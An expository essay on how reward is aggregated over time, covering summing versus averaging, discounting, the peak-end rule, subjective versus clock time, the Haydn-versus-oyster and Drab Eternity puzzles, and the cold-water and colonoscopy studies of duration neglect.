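# Adding up reward over time: what it implies for how long and how fast an agent wants to live

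## How reward adds up over time, and which time counts

The problem of aggregating reward over time is how to combine the good and bad moments of an experience, or of a whole life, into one value. It is an old problem in utilitarian ethics, which ranks actions by the pleasure and pain they cause. It entered economics in the nineteenth century, when several writers tried to treat pleasure as measurable, and psychologists took it up when they asked patients to rate a painful procedure afterward. How the moments combine affects whether an agent that cares about the reward it experiences will want an experience to go on or end, and whether it will care how fast its own mind runs.

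### Moments, valence and the zero point

A reward-moment is the smallest stretch of experience that has a single amount of reward. It might last a fraction of a second in a person, and it is a single step of the program in an artificial agent. The felt reward in a moment is its valence, or how good or bad the moment feels. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, call this "instant utility". They think researchers can measure it, at least roughly, from what people report during an experience and from physical signs such as facial expression.

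Valence runs in two directions from a neutral middle, and Kahneman and colleagues compare it with felt temperature. Someone who puts one hand in warm water and the other in warmer water will, after a while, report that neither hand feels hot or cold. The water temperatures differ, but the neutral feeling is the same, which gives the scale a natural zero. Adding up moments also requires a zero, the level at which one more moment makes the total neither better nor worse. Treating the neutral feeling as that zero is an assumption, though a fairly natural one.

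"Reward" also has a technical meaning. In reinforcement learning, a way of training artificial agents, a designer writes a rule that returns a number after each step, and training adjusts the agent towards actions that bring a larger total. This works whether or not the agent feels anything. Even in people, what guides a choice can differ from what they feel. Kahneman and colleagues describe a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He forgets the shock each time, so every morning he is indifferent between them. The toasters have the same "decision utility" (weight in his decisions) but very different "experienced utility" (how using them feels). Training reward corresponds to decision utility, and whether any feeling accompanies it is a separate question. The arithmetic below works for both kinds of reward, but a total is good or bad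 for whoever receives it only if the reward is felt.

### Five ways to get one value from many moments

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded modern utilitarianism, lists duration second, after intensity, among the things that make a pleasure or pain greater or smaller. Certainty and nearness in time come next. To judge an act, Bentham adds up the value of each pleasure it produces, does the same for the pains, and takes the balance. He thought people already reasoned this way about property, since an estate is worth more to a man the longer he will hold it.

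Bentham also recognized that pleasure and pain, unlike money, do not divide into parts one can number, in a manuscript note quoted in Quinn's *Bentham on Mensuration* (2013). Jevons, in *The theory of political economy*, nevertheless used Bentham's four circumstances as the basis for treating pleasure and pain as magnitudes. Edgeworth, in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), then imagined a "hedonimeter", a perfect instrument that traces the height of a person's pleasure from moment to moment as a curve. The quantity of happiness between two dates is the area between that curve and the zero line.

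On the sum view, the value of the whole is r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ when rewards come at separate moments, and the integral of reward over time when reward is continuous. There are at least four other candidates for how to combine reward over time.

- On the average view, the value is the sum divided by the number of moments, so length as such counts for nothing.
- A discounted sum multiplies each reward by a discount factor, a number below 1, once for every step of delay. Designers of artificial agents commonly use this rule.
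- The peak-and-end rule takes the mean of the most intense moment and the last one. Kahneman and colleagues offer it as a description of how people remember episodes, and they do not recommend it.
- A view on which shape matters gives weight to the order of the moments, for example by ranking a life that improves above one that declines through the same levels. It has no single agreed formula.

Suppose an hour at level +10 counts as 10, and someone can add an hour at +1. The table gives the result under the four rules that have a formula, and under two variations.

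| Rule | +10 for 1 hour | +10 for 1 hour, then +1 for 1 hour | +10 for 1 hour, then +1 for 9 hours | +1 for 1 hour, then +10 for 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 11 | 19 | 11 |
| Average | 10 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 5.5 |
| Discounted sum (factor 0.9 per hour) | 10 | 10.9 | 15.5 | 10 |
| Peak and end | 10 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 10 |

The added hour is pleasant throughout, and it raises the sum but nearly halves the average. With one extra hour, the average happens to equal the peak-and-end score. With nine, the average is lower, because it keeps falling as hours are added while the peak-and-end score stays the same. The last column has the same two hours as the second, in reverse order. Reversing them changes neither the sum nor the average, but someone who cares about shape may well prefer the rising version.

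### When the sum is the right value

Edgeworth offered the area under the curve as a picture, and Kahneman and colleagues give conditions under which it is the only possible way to rank experiences. They start from a profile, which records the level of reward at each instant of an experience, and ask how to rank all such profiles from worse to better. Their first three axioms, in words, are as follows.

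1. Joining a neutral stretch to an experience does not change its value.
2. Raising the level of reward at some moment never lowers the value of the whole, whatever comes before or after.
3. Replacing one part of an experience with a part that is better taken by itself makes the whole better.

Given some technical conditions (the ranking has no sudden jumps, and every profile is shorter than some maximum duration), a ranking satisfies all three if and only if it orders profiles by the integral of v(u(t)) over time. Here u(t) is the level of reward at time t, and v is a function that never decreases and maps neutral to zero. The raw ratings may only place moments in order, so a rating of 10 need not mean ten times as much pleasure as a rating of 1. The function v converts ratings into amounts that can be added. The table above shows the converted amounts.

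A fourth axiom holds that raising the level of two experiences by the same constant for the same length of time should not change their order. Together with the first two axioms, this yields the plain integral of u(t), with no need for v. Some people who accept summing over time will reject the fourth axiom. Mogensen (2025) notes in *Welfare and Felt Duration* that several philosophers believe the badness of pain grows faster than its intensity, so that one step up from severe pain matters more than one step up from mild pain. They can drop the fourth axiom, keep the first three and still sum, giving extra weight to intense moments.

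Critics of summing itself have to reject at least one of the axioms behind it. Averaging violates the first axiom, since adding a neutral hour to an hour at +10 cuts the average to 5. It also violates the third when the parts differ in length. An hour at +10 has a higher average than ten hours at +9, but if a neutral hour follows each, the averages become 5 and about 8.2, which reverses the ranking. The peak-and-end rule also conflicts with the first axiom, because a neutral ending lowers the score. Discounting satisfies that axiom when the neutral hour comes at the end, but not when it comes at the beginning, because delaying everything that follows reduces its value, for example from 10 to 9.

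Kahneman and colleagues rule out discounting at an earlier stage, by recording how long each level lasts but not when it occurs. They argue that discounting suits an agent who decides from a particular point in time and gives more weight to the near future, but nobody assesses the total reward in an episode from any particular point. Edgeworth had a similar view. He thought the factor that reduces a pleasure's weight merely because it is in the future would reach 1, meaning no discounting, only "in the ideal limit".

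Kahneman and colleagues call the third axiom the crucial one. It makes the parts of an experience separable, so how good the afternoon is does not depend on the morning. Only the time spent at each level then matters, not the order of the levels, so it makes no difference whether the experience improves or declines. (Someone who firmly believes this shape matters might reject the second axiom too, because a better start can make an experience worse overall by reducing its improvement.) Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, finds philosophical problems in both separability and neutrality about time, and suggests that both may need reconsidering.

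Kahneman and colleagues argue that separability is reasonable for feelings, though it would be unreasonable for activities. They accept that mornings affect afternoons. A strenuous walk, for example, is more welcome after hours at a computer than after hours of tennis. But the profile already records that effect, because it records how the walk feels.

This seems a good reply as far as felt reward goes. Suppose two lives contain the same feelings in opposite orders. If the person feels the decline as a decline, that feeling is already counted in the moments, so the two lives did not contain the same feelings after all. If not, the lives differ in something other than experienced reward. Kahneman and colleagues allow for that, because they apply the theory only where a separate value judgment has already made experienced reward the relevant criterion. So someone who thinks the shape of a life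 matters can accept the theorem and deny that felt reward is all that matters. A defender of the average view cannot give this answer, because they disagree about how to value felt reward itself, and they have to accept some odd results. For example, averaging implies that adding an hour at −1 after an hour at −10 makes the experience better, since the mean rises from −10 to −5.5.

### Clock time and subjective time

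An integral over time needs a measure of time, and the axioms do not supply one. Bentham did not say whether by duration he meant clock time or experienced time. Vacchablogga's blog post *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020) illustrates the choice with two pains. One lasts five minutes. The other lasts ten, but time seems to pass twice as fast during it, so the two seem equally long. "Objectivists" hold that the five-minute pain is less bad, and "subjectivists" that the two are equally bad.

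Clock time is duration as measured by an accurate clock that the subject carries. Mogensen specifies that the subject carries the clock because, under special relativity, observers in relative motion can disagree about how much time separates two events, but they all agree on what the subject's own clock recorded. Subjective time is duration measured by how much experience or mental processing takes place. Both differ from judged duration, which is how long the subject believes an experience lasted. In Mogensen's example, someone is in pain for six minutes but believes, then and ever after, that it lasted no more than five, and the mistake makes her no better off. Felt duration, which is how long an experience feels while it is happening, differs from all three, and philosophers disagree about what it consists in.

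In 1881, Edgeworth wrote that thought and feeling may run at different rates over the same amount of clock time, and he suspected that dreams combine a high rate with a low intensity. Pleasure would then have three dimensions: intensity, objective time and subjective time. He compared two states of equal clock duration. The first has an intensity about three units above zero and runs at twice the rate of the second, which has an intensity about two units above zero. Multiplying intensity by rate gives 3 × 2 = 6 for the first and 2 × 1 = 2 for the second, whereas intensity and clock time alone would give 3 and 2. He then set the correction aside as probably unimportant, because people may combine intensity and rate into a single score without noticing. If they do, multiplying that score by the rate would count the rate twice.

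Let r(t) be the reward level at clock time t, and let s(t) be the running speed, the number of moments the mind goes through per second. The total reward is the integral of r(t) if we count clock time, and the integral of r(t) × s(t) if we count moments. If s is constant and the same for everyone, the two totals differ only by a fixed multiple and give the same rankings. Edgeworth was therefore probably right to move on for ordinary human purposes, but the choice matters a good deal once minds can differ greatly in speed.

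A mind that has 10 moments a second, each at +1, has 36,000 moments in an hour. If the same mind runs 1,000 times as fast, with each moment still at +1, we can compare the fast run with the slow one in two ways, which are easy to confuse. A same-content comparison holds the sequence of experiences fixed, so the same 36,000 moments take 3.6 seconds. A same-clock comparison holds the hour fixed, so the fast mind has 36 million moments. In the table below, each moment at +1 counts as 1 in the middle column, and each second at +1 counts as 1 in the right-hand column. For pain, the totals are the same but negative.

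| | Counting moments | Counting clock time |
|---|---|---|
| **Same-content comparison:** 36,000 moments, in an hour or in 3.6 seconds | Slow 36,000; fast 36,000. Pleasure: equally good. Pain: equally bad. | Slow 3,600; fast 3.6. Pleasure: the slow run is 1,000 times better. Pain: the slow run is 1,000 times worse. |
| **Same-clock comparison:** one hour, with 36,000 or 36 million moments | Slow 36,000; fast 36 million. Pleasure: the fast mind's hour is 1,000 times better. Pain: it is 1,000 times worse. | Slow 3,600; fast 3,600. Pleasure: equally good. Pain: equally bad. |

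Whether an agent should care about its own speed therefore depends on what stays fixed. An agent that counts moments is indifferent to speed if its sequence of experiences is fixed. If it instead has a fixed hour of clock time and expects to enjoy it, it wants to run as fast as possible. An agent that counts clock time is indifferent to speed in the fixed hour, but it wants to run slowly through a fixed sequence of pleasures and quickly through a fixed sequence of pains.

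Counting moments also assumes that experience comes in separate moments. An artificial agent is built to run in steps. Human experience may or may not come in separate units, and Mogensen argues that a mind with continuous experience seems possible either way. For such a mind, a minute of pain contains no definite number of discrete experiences, or uncountably many, or exactly one. If it contains exactly one, counting moments makes eight hours of unbroken pain no worse than a second of it, which is absurd. Mogensen concludes that the discrete moment cannot be the basic unit for measuring how bad a pain is. Someone who still prefers subjective time to clock time needs another way to measure how much experience there was.

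### Longer above zero, shorter below

Whichever time it counts, an agent that sums has a simple attitude to its own continuation. It wants more time if the further moments are above zero, less if they are below, and it does not mind either way at zero. Kahneman and colleagues derive a cautious version of this from their first two axioms alone, without separability. Join a neutral hour to an experience, and by the first axiom the value is unchanged. Raise that hour from neutral to +1, and by the second the value cannot fall. So a wholly pleasant addition never makes things worse, and by the same reasoning a wholly unpleasant one never makes them better. (People often choose otherwise when they go by memory.)

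When the time ahead includes both pleasure and pain, duration matters as much as intensity. One minute at +10 followed by twenty minutes at −1 adds up to −10, so an agent that sums reward would rather skip both. In general, if the pain lasts some number of times longer than the pleasure, the pleasure outweighs it only by being more than that many times as intense. In this example the pain lasts twenty times as long, but the pleasure is only ten times as intense.

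An agent on the average view compares the next hour with its average so far rather than with zero. If its average is +10, it would decline another hour at +1, and if its average is −10, it would welcome another hour at −1. Adding the same constant to the reward at every moment shifts all averages equally, so it doesn't change the agent's preferences.

Such a shift can make a summing agent that wanted the longest life available want the shortest instead. If every moment of the fast mind's hour drops from +1 to −1, the total goes from 36 million to −36 million. The shift doesn't change the ranking of two lives with the same number of moments, because both lose the same amount. A designer can make this change to an artificial agent by editing one number, and there is a proof that it alters the agent's attitude to its own death. With felt reward, the zero point is a fact about the experience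 that someone has to discover. Misplacing it by two units per moment would misstate the total for the slow mind's hour by 72,000 and the fast mind's by 72 million.

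## A very long mild life against a short rich one

An agent that adds up its reward will prefer a faint pleasure to an intense one if the faint one lasts long enough. Crisp (1997), in a guidebook to John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism*, turned this into a choice between two lives. A soul in heaven is waiting for a life on Earth, and an angel offers it the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or the life of an oyster. Haydn will write wonderful music, be cheerful and popular, travel, and die at 77. The oyster will feel only a mild sensual pleasure, like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath. When the soul asks for Haydn's life, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes. Many people think that no length would make the oyster's life the better choice.

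### How long the oyster needs

Crisp gives no figures for the two lives, so suppose Haydn's contains 100 units of reward a year and the oyster's 0.1. Haydn's total is 77 × 100 = 7,700. The oyster reaches the same total after 7,700 ÷ 0.1 = 77,000 years and is ahead from then on. After a million years it has 100,000 units, about thirteen times as many as Haydn. Other figures would change only how long the oyster takes to catch up. If its pleasure were a thousand times fainter, it would need 77 million years.

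Giving extra weight to intense moments also only delays the point at which the oyster catches up. If the function that converts ratings into amounts shrinks the oyster's 0.1 to 0.001, the oyster needs 7.7 million years. It never catches up only if the function converts its pleasure to exactly zero. Even then, a long enough life of pleasure just strong enough to count would catch up.

On the sum view, the oyster's welfare has to be above zero for its total to catch up with Haydn's. But some philosophers think that being alive is good in itself, whatever the life contains, and then even an oyster that felt nothing might overtake Haydn. *The Neutrality of Life* argues that every version of this idea implies either that very long lives with no pleasure, knowledge or other goods are better than good human lives, or that very short lives of pure suffering are worth living. The paper concludes that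 life itself is neutral and only its contents count.

Averaging and discounting both rank Haydn's life above the oyster's, but for poor reasons. Haydn's average is 100 and the oyster's is 0.1, however long the oyster lives. But averaging would also rank a single day at 101 above Haydn's whole life. With a discount factor of 0.99 a year, Haydn's life is worth about 5,388 and an oyster's life that never ends is worth only 10. But if the soul had to sleep without dreams for 626 years before Haydn's life began, an endless oyster's life that started at once would be worth more.

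Crisp notes that the problem doesn't depend on hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for us. It arises for any theory that measures the goods in a life on one scale with a zero and equal units. Haydn's life still has a finite total if we count knowledge and friendship as well as pleasure and give each a number of units per year.

### McTaggart's oyster and Parfit's Drab Eternity

The oyster example predates Crisp's version with the angel. J. M. E. McTaggart, a British idealist philosopher, used it in the second volume of *The Nature of Existence* (1927). Kraut's *Oysters and Experience Machines* (2017) discusses McTaggart's example at length. McTaggart compared a human life that lasts a million years and has every kind of good in it with an "oyster-like" life that has very little consciousness and very little excess of pleasure over pain. He held that the oyster-like life would be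 better if it went on long enough, and would eventually be a million times better. With the figures above, it equals the human life in value after a billion years and is a million times better after a quadrillion.

McTaggart accepted this result because of his views about what can have value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John M. E. McTaggart*, he held that only conscious beings and their states are good or bad in themselves, so calling anything larger good can only describe the average or total value of its parts. He chose the total. He expected certain moralists to find the consequence repugnant, but saw no reason to think they would be right. (The encyclopedia applies this remark to populations, whereas Kraut takes the same pages to concern single lives.) He is denying that repugnance shows the oyster's life to be worse, which doesn't establish that it is better.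 People still defend the position, for example in the blog post *Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32*, subtitled "Be An Eternal Oyster".

McTaggart's view of love is hard to reconcile with his oyster example. He thought that some amount of love is better than any amount of any other good, because the value of the other goods approaches a limit and the value of love does not. If so, the value of the oyster's pleasure also approaches a limit, and a human life with enough love would be better than the oyster's life, however long the oyster lived. The two claims are consistent only if that limit is very high and a million years of human life contain too little love to reach it.

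In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (1986) replaces the oyster with a person and imagines choosing between two futures of his own. In the Century of Ecstasy, he lives for another hundred years, all of extremely high quality. In the Drab Eternity, he lives forever, but his life is always barely worth living, with nothing bad in it and nothing good except "muzak and potatoes". On the sum view, the Eternity is better, because a small daily value added up forever exceeds any finite value. Parfit thinks the Century would give him the better life, and he would choose it. He accepts that each drab day is worth living but denies that any number of them could be as good for him as the Century.

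Parfit's version removes one possible distraction, because readers don't have to imagine being a mollusc. It also makes the sum view harder to defend, because no figure for the Century, however large, would change which life has the larger total.

### Pleasures that no amount of others can equal

Parfit compares his claim to Mill's view that pleasures differ in quality as well as amount. By Mill's test, one pleasure is of higher quality than another if people who know both would not give it up for any quantity of the other. If Haydn's pleasures pass this test against the oyster's, the oyster's pleasures cannot outweigh them, however long the oyster lives.

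Crisp points out that, under this test, a pleasure is higher or lower only in comparison with another. He would rather have the taste of one café's cappuccino than any amount of the pleasure of scratching an itch, but he wouldn't give up reading philosophy for any amount of the cappuccino.

That already gives three ranks, and there could be many more. This leads to the most serious difficulty for this view, which Parfit raises himself. Mozart and muzak seem to belong to different categories, but Haydn is not far below Mozart, other music is not far below Haydn, and so on down to muzak. If no amount of muzak can equal Mozart, then somewhere on the way down there must be music that no amount of very slightly worse music can equal. This conflicts with what most people want for themselves, because they would accept a small loss of quality for a great deal more time. Parfit applies the same view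 to populations to resist the conclusion that a vast number of people with drab lives is better than ten billion with excellent ones, though he admits that the view seems to him, "at times, crazy".

Kraut nevertheless defends it and thinks it needs no explanation. He knows what a mildly pleasant taste is like and knows some of the great goods of human life, and he finds it self-evident that a life with only the first is worse, however long it lasts. He also thinks pleasure is only one part of what makes an experience good. Someone absorbed in a painting also has thoughts, memories and shifting emotions, and the oyster has none of these. Nor does he think being content is enough. He imagines a three-year-old who chooses two years of nothing but the taste of chocolate cake, and chooses it again whenever she is asked, because she has never known anything better. She is fully satisfied, but Kraut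 thinks she is missing most of what is good in life.

The weak point is the phrase "however long it lasts". Kraut can know from experience what a mild pleasure is like, but not what thousands of years of it are worth. He compares this to a student who writes many C papers and is still a worse student than one who writes a few A papers. But we judge students by the quality of their work, not the quantity, so the analogy assumes something close to the average view.

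Saunders, in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility*, instead reads Mill as treating quality and quantity as separate properties of a pleasure that people can trade against each other, as they do with wine. He argues that this lets Mill answer Crisp without an absolute ranking of pleasures. However, if the rate of exchange is fixed, a long enough oyster life is still better than Haydn's. For Haydn's life to remain better however long the oyster lives, each extra year of mild pleasure must make up for less quality than the year before, so that the total has a limit.

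### Pleasure that stops counting

Kraut considers two ways the oyster's pleasure might lose its value over time. It might stop being good for the oyster after some days or years, or each further stretch might add less, so that the total approaches a limit it never reaches. Even a very small decline can limit the total. If each year of mild pleasure is worth 0.0013% less than the year before, an endless oyster life stays below 7,700. But not every decline limits the total. If the second year is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, the total grows without limit.

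Crisp's oyster enjoys its ten millionth bask as much as its first, so a drop in pleasure can't explain why later hours would add less value. A critic who thinks they do add less has to say that one hour can be worth less than another equally pleasant hour because more hours like it came before. That means rejecting the separability of moments, the assumption that a moment's value doesn't depend on other moments, which the case for summing relies on.

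The limit must also apply to mild pleasure in particular. Suppose a formula converts the total reward in a life into a score that rises ever more slowly and never exceeds 1. The life with the larger total still gets the higher score, so the oyster still wins. For Haydn to win, the formula must cap mild pleasures separately, at a lower level than rich experiences, and there must be a reason to treat the two differently. Repetition might be such a reason, since the oyster has one experience over and over and Haydn has many.

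If total pleasure has a ceiling and total pain doesn't, another strange result is that a person can have reason to wish for a shorter life even though each year of it, taken alone, was happy. Suppose each year contains 10 units of pleasure and 1 of pain, and the pleasures count for at most 1,000 in total. After 1,000 years, the pains have cancelled everything good in that life.

### The shape of a life

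Some philosophers think we can't judge a life by adding up its moments. In *Well-Being and Time*, David Velleman argues that a good week is not just a week in which the good days outweigh the bad. He compares a life that climbs from a deprived childhood to a contented old age with one that begins in bliss and slides into misery. He thinks the first is better even if both contain the same total momentary well-being, because an event's meaning depends on its place in the story of a life. MIT's *Sensory Welfare Hedonism*, a set of course notes, quotes one of his examples, in which ten years of marital strife come before years of contentment. In one version, the person regards the bad years as a dead loss. In the other, the years were just as bad but are redeemed, because the person regards them as the foundation of their later happiness.

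Hersch and Weltman defend the opposite position, atomism, which holds that well-being at a moment is more basic than well-being over a life and that the order of episodes makes no difference. An atomist's sum already includes any pleasure a person takes in looking back on a redeemed past.

Haydn's life makes a good story, unlike the oyster's. But if a good story adds a fixed amount to the sum, a long enough oyster life will still have a higher total. A bonus of 10,000 units would raise Haydn's total to 17,700, which the oyster would pass after 177,000 years. The angel could also offer an oyster life that improves over time, with pleasure rising very slowly from 0.1 to 0.2. To rule out the oyster's life at any length, the story would have to replace the total as the measure of a life.

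Velleman comes close to this for animals. He argues that a cow cannot care about long stretches of its life, so its good and bad moments never add up to a good or bad life. Kraut describes a similar answer to McTaggart, in which the oyster may want to eat now but has no desire to eat tomorrow and no idea of itself as something that lasts. It therefore has one good now and another later, but never more good over time. This reasoning is hard to accept for pain, since it suggests that a month of pain is no worse for an animal than a minute. It also doesn't apply to Crisp's soul, which can think about the future when it chooses.

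### Boredom and reasons to go on

In his essay *The Makropulos Case* (1973), the English philosopher Bernard Williams asked whether a person could want to live forever. His example is Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, who has taken an elixir of life and has been 42 for 300 years. She has become bored and cold because everything that could happen to a woman of her character has already happened, and she refuses to take the elixir again.

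Williams explains her refusal by distinguishing two kinds of desire. Some desires are conditional on being alive, such as wanting enough to eat for as long as one lives. Others, which he calls categorical, give a person a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up. He thinks a person whose character stayed the same would run out of categorical desires in an endless life. If the person's character changed enough to supply new ones, it would be unclear why the present person should want that future.

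If boredom is only an unpleasant feeling, a sum of reward already includes it. Elina's later years are below zero, and an agent that sums reward would also choose to stop living. The oyster is never bored, so the objection doesn't apply to it. Williams's argument conflicts with summing only if categorical desires matter apart from how the time feels. In that case, someone who faced a thousand mildly pleasant years and wanted nothing from them would have no reason to live through them, even though each year would add to the total.

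The American philosopher John Martin Fischer replied that some pleasures, such as music, good meals and friendship, can be repeated without wearing out if they are well spaced. Fading memory would help too, since someone who has forgotten a symphony can discover it again. Williams could ask, though, how much a person can forget and still have a stake in the future. These replies make a very long rich life look desirable, but they give less support to the Drab Eternity, which has only muzak to repeat.

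### Sixty-six steps from torture to a mild ache

In the 1990s two American philosophers, Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin, produced an argument about pain that puts pressure on everyone who rejects the oyster. It starts from three claims that most people find believable:

1. A pain is less bad than another pain that is slightly milder but lasts much longer.
2. A series of such small reductions leads from torture to something like the itch of a mosquito bite.
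3. A period of torture is worse than a mosquito bite's itch of any length.

The first two claims imply that each pain in the series is worse than the one before. Suppose "worse than" is transitive, meaning that if C is worse than B and B is worse than A, then C is worse than A. Then the very long itch at the end is worse than the torture at the start, which contradicts the third claim.

To compare how different views handle the series, we can start it with an hour of pain at −1,000 and make the pain 10% milder and twice as long at each step. In the "With a limit" column, each further hour at the same level is worth 0.9 times the one before, so pain at any one level never totals more than ten times its hourly figure.

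| Step | Reward per hour | Duration | Plain sum | With a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1,000 | 1 hour | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| 1 | −900 | 2 hours | −1,800 | −1,710 |
| 5 | −590 | 32 hours | −18,896 | −5,702 |
| 6 | −531 | 64 hours | −34,012 | −5,308 |
| 66 | −0.96 | 8.4 quadrillion years | −7 × 10¹⁹ | −9.6 |

The sum view is consistent. Each step multiplies the total by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so each pain is worse than the last, and the itch at the end is by far the worst. Someone who sums keeps the first two claims and transitivity, and gives up the third claim. They can add that the third claim rests on a weak intuition, because nobody can picture quadrillions of years, and what they imagine is more like an itchy week. This is also the best defence of McTaggart. Sixty-six steps, each multiplying by 0.9, lead from Haydn's 100 units a year to slightly less than the oyster's 0.1.

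A critic who keeps the third claim must give up something else, and Rachels and Temkin both argued that it might be transitivity. This has a serious drawback, because an agent with intransitive preferences can go round in a circle. Starting with the itch, it would pay a little to swap each pain for the one before it in the series until it reached the torture, and then pay again to swap the torture for the itch.

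Another option is to reject one of the steps. On the view with a limit, the sixth step fails, because 32 hours at −590 is worse than any length of pain at −531. This break is less arbitrary than it looks, because it comes only after the pain has lasted a long time. An hour at −590 would still be less bad than a few hours at −531. Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve (2003) compared the argument to Zeno's paradox, in which Achilles never catches a tortoise because he always has a little further to go. On a view with a limit, there may always be a slightly milder and longer pain that is worse, but the reductions have to get smaller and smaller, so the series never reaches the itch. In the example, no pain milder than −100 an hour can be worse than the first hour of torture.

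But the limit means that after 22 hours of torture at −1,000, all the torture still to come counts for less than the first hour did, even if it never ends. This is an ugly consequence, because somebody in the 23rd hour would not think the torture ahead mattered less than the first hour.

A third reply is that no particular step is false. Pains that differ in both intensity and length may be only roughly comparable, so in the middle of the series neither of two neighbouring pains is definitely worse. This avoids a sharp break, but it leaves some ordinary choices between a shorter pain and a longer one without an answer.

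Each step in the series of pains makes things worse, often by a lot. This distinguishes the series from the old puzzle about the heap, where removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, because that puzzle depends on steps that make no difference. Parfit makes the same point in defense of a similar argument of his own about populations, in which each step makes the outcome better.

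### Adding mild years to a good life

Rejecting the oyster's life is different from refusing extra time. Suppose Haydn, at 77, could go on living for as long as he liked with the oyster's mild pleasure and lose nothing he had already enjoyed.

| View | Choose the oyster's life over Haydn's? | Add mild years to Haydn's life? |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Yes, if it lasts more than 77,000 years | Yes, without end |
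| Average | No | No, since they lower the mean |
| Higher pleasures | No | Yes, since a lesser good is still good |
| Limit on mild pleasure | No | Yes, but each year matters less |
| Shape of a life | No, if the story replaces the total | Perhaps not, if they spoil the ending |
| Categorical desires | No, since an oyster has none | Only while he wants something those years could bring |

Most people who prefer Haydn's life can therefore still want extra mild years. They disagree with the sum view about how much of the rich life to give up for them. Suppose the angel offers Haydn mild years in exchange for his last year, which is worth 100 units. On the sum view, he should accept if he gets more than a thousand mild years. Kraut's view doesn't settle the question, because he says only that a *sufficient* amount of the higher goods is better than any amount of the lower. Haydn may already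 have enough after 76 rich years, in which case the trade could be good.

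## The longer pain that people choose to repeat

Psychologists can put people through a shorter and a longer pain and ask which they would rather repeat. If the longer experience contains all the pain of the shorter one and then some more, someone who wants as little total pain as possible should never choose it. In a well-known experiment with cold water, most people chose to repeat the longer one.

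### Sixty seconds or ninety

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues paid 32 male students $10 each to put a hand in cold water. The students expected three trials. In the short trial, a student held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while hidden pumps warmed the water by about one degree. The water still hurt at 15°C, though most students found it distinctly less painful. Some students had the short trial first and others the long one.

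During each trial, the students used a dial to show their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds, the average reading was 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one. Over the long trial's extra half-minute, the average fell by 2.65 points, to about 5.7.

Each student then chose which trial to repeat, though no third trial took place. Of the 32 students, 22 (69%) chose the long one. The choice depended on whether the ending had felt better. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the 11 who felt little or no improvement. Kahneman and colleagues ran the experiment again without the dial, in case reporting discomfort had drawn attention to the final moments. The result held up, with 24 of 37 people choosing the long trial. About a third of the people in each run chose the short trial.

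After choosing, the students rated the long trial, on average, as less uncomfortable overall and easier to cope with than the short one. Just over half of them (17 of 32) knew that the long trial had lasted longer, while nine reported no difference and six thought it had been shorter. Their choices correlated strongly with which trial they remembered as less uncomfortable (0.80) and only weakly with which they thought was longer (0.16).

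### The peak-end rule and duration neglect

Kahneman and colleagues explain the choice by the peak-end rule. If the worst and last moments count equally, then on the average readings the short trial scores about 8.4, because its worst moment was also its last. The long trial scores (8.3 + 5.7) ÷ 2 = 7.0, so people remember it as milder. The rule implies duration neglect, meaning that an experience's length has little or no effect on how people judge it afterwards.

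In an earlier study, Varey and Kahneman showed people lists of discomfort ratings from 0 to 10, supposedly made every five minutes by someone having an unpleasant experience. People judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although it is the same series with five more minutes of discomfort. The table scores both, along with two invented series. Higher scores are worse.

| Discomfort every five minutes | Sum | Average | Peak and end |
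|---|---|---|---|
| 2-5-8 | 15 | 5 | 8 |
| 2-5-8-4 | 19 | 4.75 | 6 |
| 2-5-8-6 | 21 | 5.25 | 7 |
| 2-2-5-5-8-8 | 30 | 5 | 8 |

The extra five minutes at 4 raise the sum from 15 to 19 but lower the peak-end score from 8 to 6. They also lower the average slightly, so this comparison can't show whether people use the peak-end rule or take an average. The third series could show this, because ending at 6 raises the average but still lowers the peak-end score. Each level in the last series lasts twice as long as in the first, which doubles the sum but leaves the average and the peak-end score unchanged. Duration neglect is therefore evidence against summing, but it is consistent with both averaging and the peak-end rule.

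In Varey and Kahneman's data, peak and end together accounted for 94% of the variation in people's judgments, and duration added only another 3%. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) found much the same with short films, which ranged from penguins at play to an amputation. Each film had two versions, one three times as long as the other, and its length did not help to predict how pleasant or unpleasant people said it had been.

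### Two studies of colonoscopy

In a 1996 study, Redelmeier and Kahneman recorded the pain of 154 patients during a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a flexible camera, and of 133 patients during lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones with shock waves. The colonoscopy patients rated their pain every 60 seconds, then judged the whole procedure immediately afterwards and again a month later. The pain at the worst moment and during the last three minutes predicted these judgments well. Kahneman and colleagues report that the procedures lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, yet length had no significant effect on what patients remembered. The doctors and nurses in the room also neglected duration when they rated each patient's discomfort.

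Nobody controlled how those procedures ended, so Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) ran a randomized trial with 682 patients, reported in *Memories of colonoscopy*. For 345 of them, the doctor removed the instrument in the usual way. For the other 337, the doctor first left its tip resting in the rectum for up to three minutes, which hurts less than moving it. The patients did not know which procedure they were having. Once a minute, they rated their pain by moving a marker on a screen between "no pain" and "extreme pain", and a computer converted the marker's position into a score from 0 to 10.

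The patients with the added interval had less pain in the last three minutes (1.7 against 2.5). Afterwards they rated their total discomfort at 4.4 out of 10, compared with 4.9 in the other group. They also ranked the procedure as slightly less bad relative to other unpleasant experiences, such as a visit to the dentist.

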